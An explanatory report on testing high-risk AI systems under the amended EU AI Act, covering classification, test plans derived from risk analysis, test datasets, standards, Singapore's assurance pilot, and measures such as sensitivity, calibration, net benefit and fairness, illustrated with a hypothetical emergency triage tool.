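# Testing High-Risk AI Systems: Test Plans, Test Datasets and Triggers for Re-Testing

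## What counts as a high-risk AI system, and what testing must come before its use?

A high-risk AI system is one that a law or a regulator subjects to strict duties because its errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Examples can include software that ranks job applicants, decides on unemployment benefits or orders the queue in an emergency department. To test such a system, testers run it on cases whose correct answers they already know, score its outputs and compare the scores with thresholds set beforehand. Most testing happens before anyone relies on the system, but some must be repeated later because developers update their software and because patients, job markets and hospitals change.

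The EU AI Act, a regulation that the European Union adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026 through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives a detailed legal definition of high-risk AI systems. Under the Act, a system's use matters more than its technology. The same language model probably falls under the high-risk duties when it is part of a tool that screens benefit claims, but not when it drafts marketing copy. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archive copy of the original law, includes promotional material and sales statements in this definition as well as the manual, so a use that the provider advertises counts even if the manual leaves it out.

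### Regulated products and listed uses

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways, one of which is under product safety law. Annex I to the Act lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys, medical devices and motor vehicles. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the system must be a product covered by these laws or a safety component of one. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale.

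An AI system can be a "safety component" even if it was not designed for safety. The European Commission's draft guidance, *High-risk AI in regulated products*, gives the example of software that times the closing of lift doors. Its maker may only want the lift to run efficiently, but the software qualifies because a malfunction could injure someone. A music recommender in a connected toy does not qualify, because its failure harms nobody. The 2026 amendments narrowed the term a little by excluding AI that serves solely for such things as convenience, performance optimisation or the quality control of non-safety features (official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). However, the next paragraph of that text still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the lift-door software appears to remain a safety component.

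The other route is Annex III, which lists particular uses, such as deciding on admission to a school or university, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can still argue that a listed system poses no significant risk of harm and so is not high-risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. A provider who relies on this argument must document the reasoning before launch and register the system. Listed systems that profile people are always high-risk.

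Small differences in function can decide whether an AI system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page includes draft examples of tools for emergency calls. A tool that transcribes poor-quality calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk because it does not evaluate the call, but one that checks calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency, to help the call-taker judge severity, is high-risk. A single software update could therefore change a product's classification. The examples belong to guidelines that the Commission published for feedback on 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026), and they do not bind courts.

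A hypothetical triage tool for an emergency department reads what the reception desk records about each arrival, such as age, means of arrival and the complaint in the patient's own words, and flags the patients a nurse should see first. The nurse makes the clinical assessment, and the tool makes no diagnosis. Annex III includes emergency patient triage under essential services, and the European Commission counts this kind of tool as high-risk, although it has no clinical assessment or diagnostic functions. If the provider added a diagnostic function, the tool would probably also become a medical device. It could then fall under both routes, and the provider would have to follow the assessment procedure in medical-device law.

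### Who must test, and against what

The provider must test the system. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. A hospital that buys the triage tool is a deployer, but if it commissions one and runs it under its own name, it is a provider and has a provider's duties.

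A company can also become a provider by turning somebody else's system into a high-risk one. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Suppliers of components, including general-purpose AI models, must agree in writing on the information and access the provider will get. This matters a good deal for tools built on a large language model, because the company selling the tool may know little about how the model was made.

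Three paragraphs of Article 9, on risk management, contain the core testing duties. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives their amended text. Under paragraph 6, testing must help the provider find the right measures against the system's risks. It must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the other requirements for high-risk systems. If a test shows that the triage tool misses many infants, the provider can retrain the model, restrict the tool to adults or warn hospitals, and should then test again. A good accuracy score alone does not meet the duty, because the other requirements include human oversight and record-keeping.

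Paragraph 7 permits testing in real-world conditions before the system goes on the market. Such testing is a temporary trial outside the laboratory under a written plan. The 2026 amendments extended this option, which already covered the uses in Annex III, to many regulated products.

Under paragraph 8, the provider must test the system as appropriate during development and, in any event, before it goes on the market or into service. The tests must be made against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is a quantity such as the share of urgent patients whom the tool flags, and a threshold is the figure that this quantity has to reach. Defining them beforehand matters because a provider who sets the threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that the system meets.

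The Act does not define "probabilistic". On the most natural reading, a system that sometimes errs passes or fails on its error rates, so a single wrong answer does not make it fail. On a stricter reading, the provider would also have to state how confident it can be that the true error rate meets the threshold. Article 9 sets no maximum error rate, confidence level or minimum number of test cases, so the provider has to choose them and be ready to defend the choice.

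Article 10, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If a system involves no training, such as a set of hand-written rules, these criteria still apply to its test data. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Robustness here means that the system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies in its surroundings. Cybersecurity includes resistance to people who tamper with the training data or craft inputs to fool the model. The provider must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so a hospital choosing a triage tool should find these figures there.

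### Training, tuning and test sets

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. The model learns from the training set, which for the triage tool might be several years of past arrivals, each with a record of how urgent the case proved to be. Developers use the tuning set to choose settings during development, such as how high an arrival's score must be for the tool to flag it. They keep the test set out of both training and tuning, and use it for an independent evaluation of the finished system.

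The test set has to be kept separate from the data used to choose settings, because choosing a setting also fits the system to that data. If a developer tries fifty cut-offs and keeps the one that does best on a given set of patients, part of its success comes from chance patterns in that set, which new patients will not repeat.

"Validation" can mean different things in the Act and in medical research. In the Act's definitions, as AGORA reproduces them, "validation data" is used for tuning a system and "testing data" for evaluating it independently before launch. Medical researchers usually use "validation" to mean the evaluation of a finished model, and call it "external validation" when the patients come from another hospital or a later period. A sentence such as "we validated the model on 4,000 patients" can therefore describe either a step in development or the final evaluation, and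 a hospital that reads it in a supplier's brochure should ask which one the supplier means.

### Who checks the provider's work

Before launch, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which establishes that it meets the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, including emergency triage, the provider does this itself by checking its own quality management and technical documentation. Providers of biometric systems, however, may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated.

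For most regulated products, the AI requirements become part of the assessment that product law already requires. For example, a notified body that examines a medical device also examines its AI. Some product laws let a manufacturer forgo outside assessment if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, the manufacturer can use that option only if it has also followed standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

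So nobody outside the company has to see the triage tool's test results before the first hospital starts using it. Authorities can demand the documentation later, perhaps after something has gone wrong. Much therefore depends on how honestly a self-assessing provider plans and reports its tests.

### When the duties begin

None of these testing duties applies yet. The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the regulation moved their start to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028.

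Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. A triage tool that a private hospital installs in November 2027 and does not change might never have to meet Article 9. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

The testing articles will not apply directly to some products. Section B of Annex I covers vehicles and aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery. AI in these products can count as high-risk, but requirements for testing it must come from the products' own laws. The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where to limit the Act's requirements for other regulated products because existing product law protects people equally well. A medical-device maker planning tests today therefore cannot be sure which of the Act's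 duties will still apply.

### The missing standards

Providers had expected to learn the practical detail from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement, which is called a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard and submitted its reference for the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

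The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are late with the documents that the Commission requested in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. In October 2025, they announced an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final formal vote if it gets a positive result in public enquiry (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

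One standard, EN 18286 on the provider's quality management system, has been published. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, already listed it as published in July 2026, whereas the European Parliament dates its publication to October. The standards closest to testing are still in preparation: prEN 18228 on risk management, prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of datasets, prEN 18283 on bias, and prEN 18229-4 on accuracy and robustness. A provider can comply without them by working directly from the Act, but it is not presumed to comply and has little official guidance on what "appropriate" means in Article 9(8).

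The way these documents are drafted is in dispute. A civil society organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the standards bodies do not have to disclose who works on the drafts and do not publish minutes of their meetings. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the drafters' decisions are not only technical, because they affect how high-risk systems protect fundamental rights. The inquiry closed on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness. The request does not change the drafts or their timetable.

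### The American comparison

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices that contain AI before their makers may sell them. A maker of moderate-risk software usually submits evidence, including test results, that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. FDA staff read that evidence, so the product gets more outside scrutiny than the hypothetical triage tool would get in Europe under Annex III.

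The White House Office of Management and Budget set the rules for the federal government's own use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The agency that uses the system (the "deployer" in the EU Act's terms) must ensure that it is tested before deployment. If the agency cannot inspect a vendor's model, it can query the service and study the answers, or send the vendor test data and obtain the results.

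### The triage tool in numbers

Suppose the provider runs the triage tool on the records of 10,000 arrivals, of whom 500 were urgent.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool flags the patient | 465 | 1,900 | 2,365 |
| Tool does not flag the patient | 35 | 7,600 | 7,635 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. The tool flags 465 of the 500 urgent patients and misses 35, so its sensitivity is 93%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system leaves unflagged. The tool leaves 7,600 of the 9,500 non-urgent patients unflagged, so its specificity is 80%.

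Only 465 of the 2,365 flags are right, about one in five, even though both figures look respectable. This is because non-urgent patients outnumber urgent ones by nineteen to one, so wrongly flagging a fifth of them produces about four times as many false flags as correct ones. A nurse using the tool will give most of the extra attention to people who could have waited, and may in time stop trusting the flags.

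Whether 93% is good enough depends on the minimum sensitivity the provider set before the test. The tool failed if that minimum was 95%, but passed, at least on these 10,000 arrivals, if it was 90%.

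## How is a test plan built from a risk analysis?

The test on 10,000 arrivals measured how often the triage tool flags urgent patients. It could not show whether a misspelt complaint changes the flag, or whether nurses neglect patients the tool does not flag. A provider could think of hundreds of such questions but has time to test only some of them. It records its choice in a written test plan, which sets out in advance what testers will examine, why, how, on what data and against which thresholds.

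Article 17(1)(d) of the EU AI Act makes testing part of the provider's quality management system. The provider must have procedures for examination, test and validation before, during and after development, and must decide how often to carry them out. The Act does not specify which tests to use. Under the relevant standards, the provider derives them from a risk analysis, first working out how the system could hurt people and then designing tests to find out how likely each harm is.

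### What the standards require

*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025) is a technical specification that applies ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a general series on software testing, to AI systems. Testers start from the risks of a system, its development and its maintenance, then choose practices and techniques that suit those risks. The full text is for sale, but a free preview gives the scope and the headings, which cover test levels, tests for data quality and AI models, and an annex with an example risk assessment.

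The European counterpart is prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft that CEN-CENELEC issued for comment in May 2026. Its clause 8, on testing, covers the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. It comes after risk evaluation and before risk control, so test results can guide the choice of safeguards. The free preview defines a test plan as a detailed description of the test objectives and of "the means and schedule for achieving them". The plan belongs in the provider's risk management file. Providers must also set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels. iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *AI Risk Management*, gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date, about eight months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

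The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), requires test plans to suit the system's intended purpose and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. Plans must include numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting a result, and describe the test conditions so that others can reproduce the test. The final wording may differ. EN 18286 became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers that follow it therefore gain a presumption of conformity, but only with the requirements that the standard covers.

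### From intended purpose to a rule for failure

The provider begins with the intended purpose, because a test result means little until it is clear whom the system is for. The triage tool is meant for arrivals of all ages. The provider then considers foreseeable misuse, which is accidental or deliberate use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. For example, a crowded department might let patients the tool has not flagged wait for hours without a nurse checking them.

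The provider then lists hazards, or possible sources of harm, and traces how each one could harm a person. Suppose the tool reads short, misspelt complaints badly. A man having a stroke types four garbled words, the tool does not flag him, no nurse checks the waiting room, and treatment comes too late. Writing out every step is useful because different steps need different tests. One test would examine how the model handles short complaints, and another would examine whether nurses still check unflagged patients.

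In CEN-CENELEC's draft, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the earlier example, the tool wrongly flagged 1,900 of 10,000 arrivals, and each false flag may delay other patients by a few minutes. A missed stroke might happen only once in 20,000 arrivals but can kill, so the provider would probably put more effort into testing for missed strokes. Before testing, most of these probabilities are guesses, so it makes sense to test the hazards the provider is least certain about as well as those with the highest estimated risk.

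Each hazard leads to a test objective, the reason for running a test. Here the objective would be to find out whether the tool flags strokes that patients describe in a few misspelt words. The test item is the thing under test, which can be a software component, the whole system or even a user guide. The plan should name the item's exact version, since a result for version 2.1 may not hold for version 2.2. It then specifies the method, the data, the measure and the acceptance threshold.

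The provider should decide before the test what happens if the system fails, just as it sets the thresholds in advance. A rule might block release after a failure until the provider has changed the tool or narrowed its intended purpose, and forbid anyone to turn a fail into a pass by running the same test again. Remedies also need testing, because a warning that the tool is unsuitable for infants protects them only if the reception staff read it.

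Part of the plan for the triage tool might look like this:

| Hazard | Test | Data | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patient gets no flag | Compare flags with how urgent each case proved to be | Past arrivals kept out of development | Sensitivity |
| Tool misses infants more often than adults | Score each age group separately | The same arrivals, with extra infants | Sensitivity in each age group |
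| Wording of the complaint changes the flag | Reword complaints without changing their meaning | Pairs of original and reworded records | Share of pairs with different flags |
| Receptionist leaves out the age or mistypes it | Damage records on purpose | Copies of real records with ages deleted or altered | Share of damaged records that trigger a warning |
| Major accident overloads the system | Simulate a surge | Invented arrivals at five times the normal rate | Delay before a flag appears |
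| Nurses stop checking unflagged patients | Watch nurses work with the tool | Staged cases, some with wrong outputs | Share of the tool's misses that nurses catch |

A full plan would add to each row a threshold, a version number, a date, a responsible person and the rule for failure.

### Data, model, system and people

The table lists tests for different kinds of faults, some of which are already present in the data. For example, if a hospital records infants' ages in months but the model uses years, a nine-month-old will be processed as a nine-year-old. Testers can find such errors, along with duplicate and incomplete records, before they run the model.

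A test of the model feeds it cases directly and scores the outputs, as in the test on 10,000 arrivals. It can also check calibration, meaning whether about 10% of the patients the model gives a 10% chance of being urgent turn out to be urgent. A test of the whole system also covers the reception software, the network and the nurse's screen, because a delay in any of them could make a correct flag appear only after the patient has collapsed.

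The last level of testing includes the people who use the tool. Suppose that in a trial, nurses act on 400 of the tool's 465 correct flags and notice 20 of the 35 urgent patients it missed. Together, the nurses and the tool catch 420 of 500 urgent patients, or 84%, although the tool alone has a sensitivity of 93%. If the nurses had caught 430 without the tool, then the tool would have made the department worse at catching urgent patients, despite passing its model test.

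It is easy to leave out tests of human oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's requirements with practical checks. It divides these into tests, which measure behaviour, and controls, such as procedures, documents and organisational safeguards. All its checks for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over manually. That seems too weak for a triage tool, because an override button lets nurses overrule the tool, but only a test with nurses can show whether they notice when they should.

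### Techniques

An overall score can hide a group for whom the system works badly, so testers also measure its performance by subgroup. If 40 of the 500 urgent patients were infants and the tool flagged 28 of them, its sensitivity would be 70% for infants and 95% for the other urgent patients (437 of 460). The overall figure would still be 93%.

Boundary cases lie at or close to a point where the system's behaviour should change. If the tool applies a different rule to children under two, testers try ages of 23, 24 and 25 months, because a programmer can easily write "up to two" instead of "under two". They also try the extremes, such as a newborn and a patient aged 110.

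Testers corrupt inputs to imitate the errors that occur in real use. They delete fields, swap digits or cut a complaint off in mid-sentence. The best response to a badly damaged record may be a warning rather than a guess, and the plan should define which response counts as correct. Testers can also disrupt the system around the model, for instance by cutting its connection to the reception software. Buscemi and colleagues list this kind of controlled fault injection among their resilience tests.

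In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people search for inputs that defeat the system. Testers of the triage tool might rewrite minor complaints until the tool flags them, as an impatient patient could learn to do. The failure rate in such a test shows how hard the system is to fool. It does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because the testers chose inputs to cause failures.

Simulation creates situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as a coach crash that brings in forty casualties within an hour. But simulated patients have only the features that somebody thought to give them.

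Many of these tests need a correct answer for each case, which may mean paying doctors to review thousands of records. Metamorphic testing avoids much of this cost. Testers change an input in a way that should not matter and check that the output stays the same. For example, "Pain in my chest since this morning" and "since this morning my chest hurts" should get the same result. If testers reword 2,000 complaints and the flag changes in 60 pairs, at least one output in each of those pairs is wrong, because both versions describe the same patient. The testers have then found at least 60 errors without asking a doctor about any individual case.

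Some metamorphic tests instead check whether a change moves the score in the right direction. For example, adding "and I can't breathe" to a complaint should never lower the patient's score. Both kinds of test detect inconsistency but cannot detect an error that the system makes every time, so a tool that never flags anyone would pass every rewording test. Experts also have to approve the changes, because replacing "arrived by ambulance" with "arrived on foot" removes medical information, even though it may look like a clerical edit.

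### Systems built on a language model

Suppose the provider now adds a large language model that reads the complaint and writes the nurse a short reason for each flag. Testing becomes harder because the output can vary between runs and more than one wording can be correct.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested real applications of this kind. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched it in February 2025. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Nine applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. They included a tool for screening job candidates and a hospital's system for summarising medical reports. The organisers did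 not seek access to the test results, so the pilot is evidence of how testing works in practice, but not of how often such applications fail.

Participants in 13 of the 17 cases had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Testers used simulation for ten applications, application-specific data for nine, red-teaming for seven and standard benchmarks for only five. Benchmarks helped with general risks such as toxic content, but could not check answers drawn from an organisation's own documents. Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, and many needed 50 to 100 hours of work in total. That much testing may be enough to find common faults in a staff chatbot, but it is weak evidence that a system is safe when its rare errors can kill people.

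The firm that examined a public health chatbot found that testing deployed applications differs significantly from testing models, partly because of the interfaces and components around the model (AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025)). Testing the chatbot's language model alone would therefore not have been enough.

Variation between runs made results hard to repeat in three cases. A plan can deal with this by calling for several runs of each test case and stating beforehand how to count the results. A model that handles a test case correctly in 95% of runs has only about a 60% chance of getting ten independent runs all correct. The average over runs estimates what nurses will usually see, and the worst run gives an idea of what one unlucky patient might get. The pilot's testers measured how similar the drafts from identical inputs were for an application that writes emails to a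 bank's wealthy clients. Such a measure can miss a small but vital difference, like a dropped "not".

Testers need criteria for judging open-ended answers, and the names of those criteria can mislead. AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", which can mean that the source supports the answer or only that the source does not contradict it. If a model says a patient smokes when the record does not mention smoking, the answer fails under the stricter meaning but passes under the looser one.

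At Changi General Hospital, testers found a way to rely less on general quality scores when testing an application that extracts facts from patients' reports and recommends follow-up according to medical guidelines. A wrong number of polyps from a colonoscopy could make a summary useless, even if a standard score treated it as one fact among many. The testing firm SoftServe compared the extracted facts with an expert's version, then used ordinary code to run those facts through the guideline's decision tree and determine which recommendation should follow. These checks also helped testers locate the stage where an error arose.

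In at least 13 of the 17 cases, a second language model graded some of the answers. This is much cheaper than human grading, but the grader makes mistakes. Suppose it passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If 90% of the answers are good, it will pass 81% of the total correctly and 2% by mistake, so the score will be 83%.

Testers can correct this bias if they know how often the grader passes correct answers and how often it passes wrong ones. They subtract the pass rate for wrong answers from the score, then divide by the difference between the two pass rates: (0.83 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.90. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction that uses a set of human-labelled answers, with confidence intervals that reflect the uncertainty in both that set and the test. The correction can mislead if the human-labelled answers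 are easier to grade than those in the test. In a guest article for the pilot's report, Leigh Bates of the consultancy PwC also warned of bias if the grader and the application share a model family, though PwC had not observed this in its own assessments.

A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed the pilot in July 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that 30 applications have been tested. This probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group produced 13 case studies. The new cases include an AI agent for hiring and a chatbot that junior doctors consult about diagnosis and doses. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections Insights and Readiness for 2026* concludes from the programme that organisations cannot copy guardrails, the filters on a model's inputs and outputs, from one use to another.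 The same is probably true of test plans, which is a good reason to start each one from the intended purpose.

### Who should run the tests

The provider of the triage tool may test it without outside help. Its developers know the tool's weak points, but they share the assumptions behind it and benefit if it passes. A separate team in the same company is somewhat freer to report bad news, and an outside firm is freer still, although a firm that the provider pays may want to be hired again.

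Singapore's pilot required an outside tester for every application, but each deployer defined the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers examined only some of them. Even a fully independent tester will miss a hazard that lies outside the plan. Independence therefore matters in listing hazards and setting thresholds, as well as in running the test. CEN-CENELEC's draft on quality management mentions review by independent experts, but only as one option for checking risks to fundamental rights. The triage provider could go further at little cost by asking an emergency doctor with no stake in the product to review the plan and letting a hospital hold the test records.

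On 18 May 2026 Singapore announced an accreditation programme for AI testers, intended to recognise competent outside firms. Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, a testing firm interested in joining, said accreditation lets such firms prove their competence, their independence and the consistency of their methods. Accreditation should help a hospital tell a capable tester from a poor one, but it does not change who pays for the testing.

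### Hazards that nobody imagined

A test plan that starts from a list of hazards can miss any hazard not on the list. Suppose new reception software puts "abdominal pain" at the top of its menu, and hurried clerks start choosing it for almost everyone. The triage tool could pass every test in the table above and still fail in that hospital.

One reply is exploratory testing, in which testers work without a script and choose each test based on what they have just seen. The risk-based 29119 series, which ISO/IEC applies to AI, supports unscripted as well as scripted testing. An experienced nurse who spends an afternoon with the tool at the reception desk might notice that too many patients have the same complaint and investigate. However, exploratory testing depends heavily on the tester's skill, and it cannot give a failure rate because the tester chooses cases by intuition.

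Incident records give planners examples of real failures, so they don't have to imagine them all. Before launch, the provider can study delayed treatment under the old triage system and faults in similar tools elsewhere. After launch, it can also use its own incidents, and CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management has a clause on collecting and reviewing such information. The pilot's organisers also recommended looking at cases where users ignore or overrule the output. However, these records contain only what somebody noticed, so a patient's deterioration after a long wait may never be recorded as a failure of the tool.

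A large random sample of ordinary arrivals also offers protection, because drawing it requires no theory of what might go wrong. If the sample included hospitals with the new menu, the clerks' habit would probably show up as lower sensitivity there. A provider can therefore reserve part of the testing budget for random cases and unscripted work, and add a row to the plan whenever either reveals a new hazard. The objection still mostly holds for rare failures in a new kind of system, where there are no past incidents to study and a random sample will probably contain no examples.

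## What should be measured, and what score is good enough?

The test plan for the triage tool names a measure for each hazard but does not yet set acceptance thresholds. Choosing them is hard because a tool can score well on one measure and very poorly on another.

### Accuracy and predictive value

In statistics, accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right. In the test on 10,000 arrivals, the tool correctly flagged 465 urgent patients and correctly left 7,600 non-urgent patients unflagged, so its accuracy was about 81%. A tool that flagged nobody would be right about all 9,500 non-urgent patients and score 95%, although it would miss every urgent one.

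Accuracy is a misleading measure here because urgent patients are rare and because it counts a missed stroke the same as an unnecessary flag. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app could score about as well across the general population by always answering "no melanoma".

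The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", meaning a system's ability to perform its task. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the European Commission describes accuracy this way in its request for standards and warns against confusing it with statistical accuracy. The provider can therefore use measures other than statistical accuracy, but must list them in the technical documentation and justify them.

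Sensitivity and specificity are better because they measure the two kinds of error separately. However, a nurse can't tell from either one how likely a flag is to be right. The positive predictive value gives that probability, which is about one in five for the triage tool. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who are non-urgent. It is 99.5% for this tool, so about one unflagged patient in 218 is urgent.

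Predictive values depend heavily on the base rate, the share of arrivals who are urgent. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 34% of flags would be correct in a hospital where 10% of arrivals are urgent, but only 4.5% in one where 1% are. A hospital should therefore recalculate a supplier's predictive values using its own base rate.

### Calibration

The tool calculates a probability that each patient is urgent and flags those above a cut-off. Testers can use AUROC to measure how well these probabilities rank patients. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent patient gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

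A model can rank patients well by risk and still give them the wrong probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women whose data had not been used to develop it, ADNEX had an AUROC, a measure of ranking, of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors who relied on the reduced probabilities would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

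Calibration tests catch such errors. The simplest compares the expected number of cases with the actual number. If the triage tool's probabilities for 10,000 arrivals add up to 400 expected urgent patients but 500 turn out to be urgent, the tool underestimates risk on average. But the totals could match even if the tool underestimated the risk for infants and overestimated it for adults. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a calibration plot, which compares predicted with actual risk from the lowest probabilities to the highest. Testers can draw one for each age group.

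### Net benefit

Good ranking and calibration do not establish that a hospital should use the tool. That also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Net benefit takes this into account by subtracting false flags from correct ones after giving them a smaller weight:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1−p)

TP is the number of correct flags (true positives), FP the number of false flags (false positives) and n the number of patients. The doctors choose p, the lowest probability of urgency at which a nurse should see a patient first. If they set p at 5%, they accept up to 19 false flags for each urgent patient found, so each false flag counts for one nineteenth of a correct one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares this weight to the exchange rate a wine importer needs when buying in euros and selling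 in dollars.

For the triage tool at p = 5%, the net benefit is 0.0465 − 0.19 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.0365. This is equivalent to finding 365 urgent patients among 10,000 arrivals with no false flags.

A hospital could also treat all patients alike without a model, so the tool has to beat both flagging everyone and flagging nobody. Flagging everyone finds all 500 urgent patients but produces 9,500 false flags, so its net benefit is 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.05/0.95 = 0. Flagging nobody also has a net benefit of 0, and the tool's is higher.

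Doctors may disagree about p. Clinicians from different countries who were asked about ADNEX gave values from 5% to 40%. It therefore makes sense to calculate net benefit across the range of reasonable values, a method called decision curve analysis. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026), a study of screening for opioid misuse, used values from 5% to 50%. The triage tool's present flags have a higher net benefit than both alternatives at any p between about 0.5% and 19.6%, so two doctors who prefer 2% and 10% can agree that the tool is worth using. At 20%, where one correct flag offsets only four false ones, the tool's net benefit falls just below zero.

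The calculation assumes that nurses act on every flag. If they act on only 400 of the 465 correct flags, as in the staged trial described earlier, the real benefit is smaller. Vickers and colleagues also note that the basic formula leaves out the time and trouble of running a model, though analysts can subtract an estimate of any harm the test itself causes.

In some popular scores, the weighting of errors is less explicit. The F1 score combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and leaves out the 7,600 patients whom the tool correctly classified as negative. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures on two criteria: whether correct probabilities get the best expected score, and whether the measure is either purely statistical or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both criteria.

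### Choosing the cut-off

The doctors should choose p on medical grounds. Some developers instead choose the cut-off that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. This treats the two as equally important and in effect sets the cut-off at the base rate. In a hospital where only 2% of arrivals are urgent, the cut-off would fall to about 2%, even though a missed stroke does no more harm there than elsewhere.

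If the model is well calibrated, the tool can flag every patient whose predicted probability is at least p. If p is 5% but patients with a score of 3% already have a 5% chance of being urgent, the developer has to correct the scores or lower the cut-off to 3%. Either adjustment uses known patient outcomes to fit the tool, so the developer should make it on the tuning set, not the test set. The provider freezes the model and the cut-off before testing.

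### When fairness measures conflict

Checking each group separately can produce results that look unfair whatever the provider does. Suppose 10% of older arrivals and 4% of younger ones are urgent, and the tool has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both groups.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arrivals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Urgent | 100 | 40 |
| Urgent and flagged | 90 | 36 |
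| Not urgent but flagged | 180 | 192 |
| Share of flags that are right | 33% | 16% |

The tool makes errors at the same rates in both groups, yet a flag is twice as likely to be right for an older patient. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that explains why. With b for the base rate and PPV for the positive predictive value, it is:

False positive rate = b/(1−b) × (1−PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

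For a third of its flags to be correct in both groups at 90% sensitivity, the tool would have to flag 20% of non-urgent older patients but only 7.5% of non-urgent younger ones. The provider could equalise the reliability of the flags or the error rates, but not both. Even the 7.5% might not be achievable, because raising the cut-off for younger patients would also make the tool miss more of the urgent ones.

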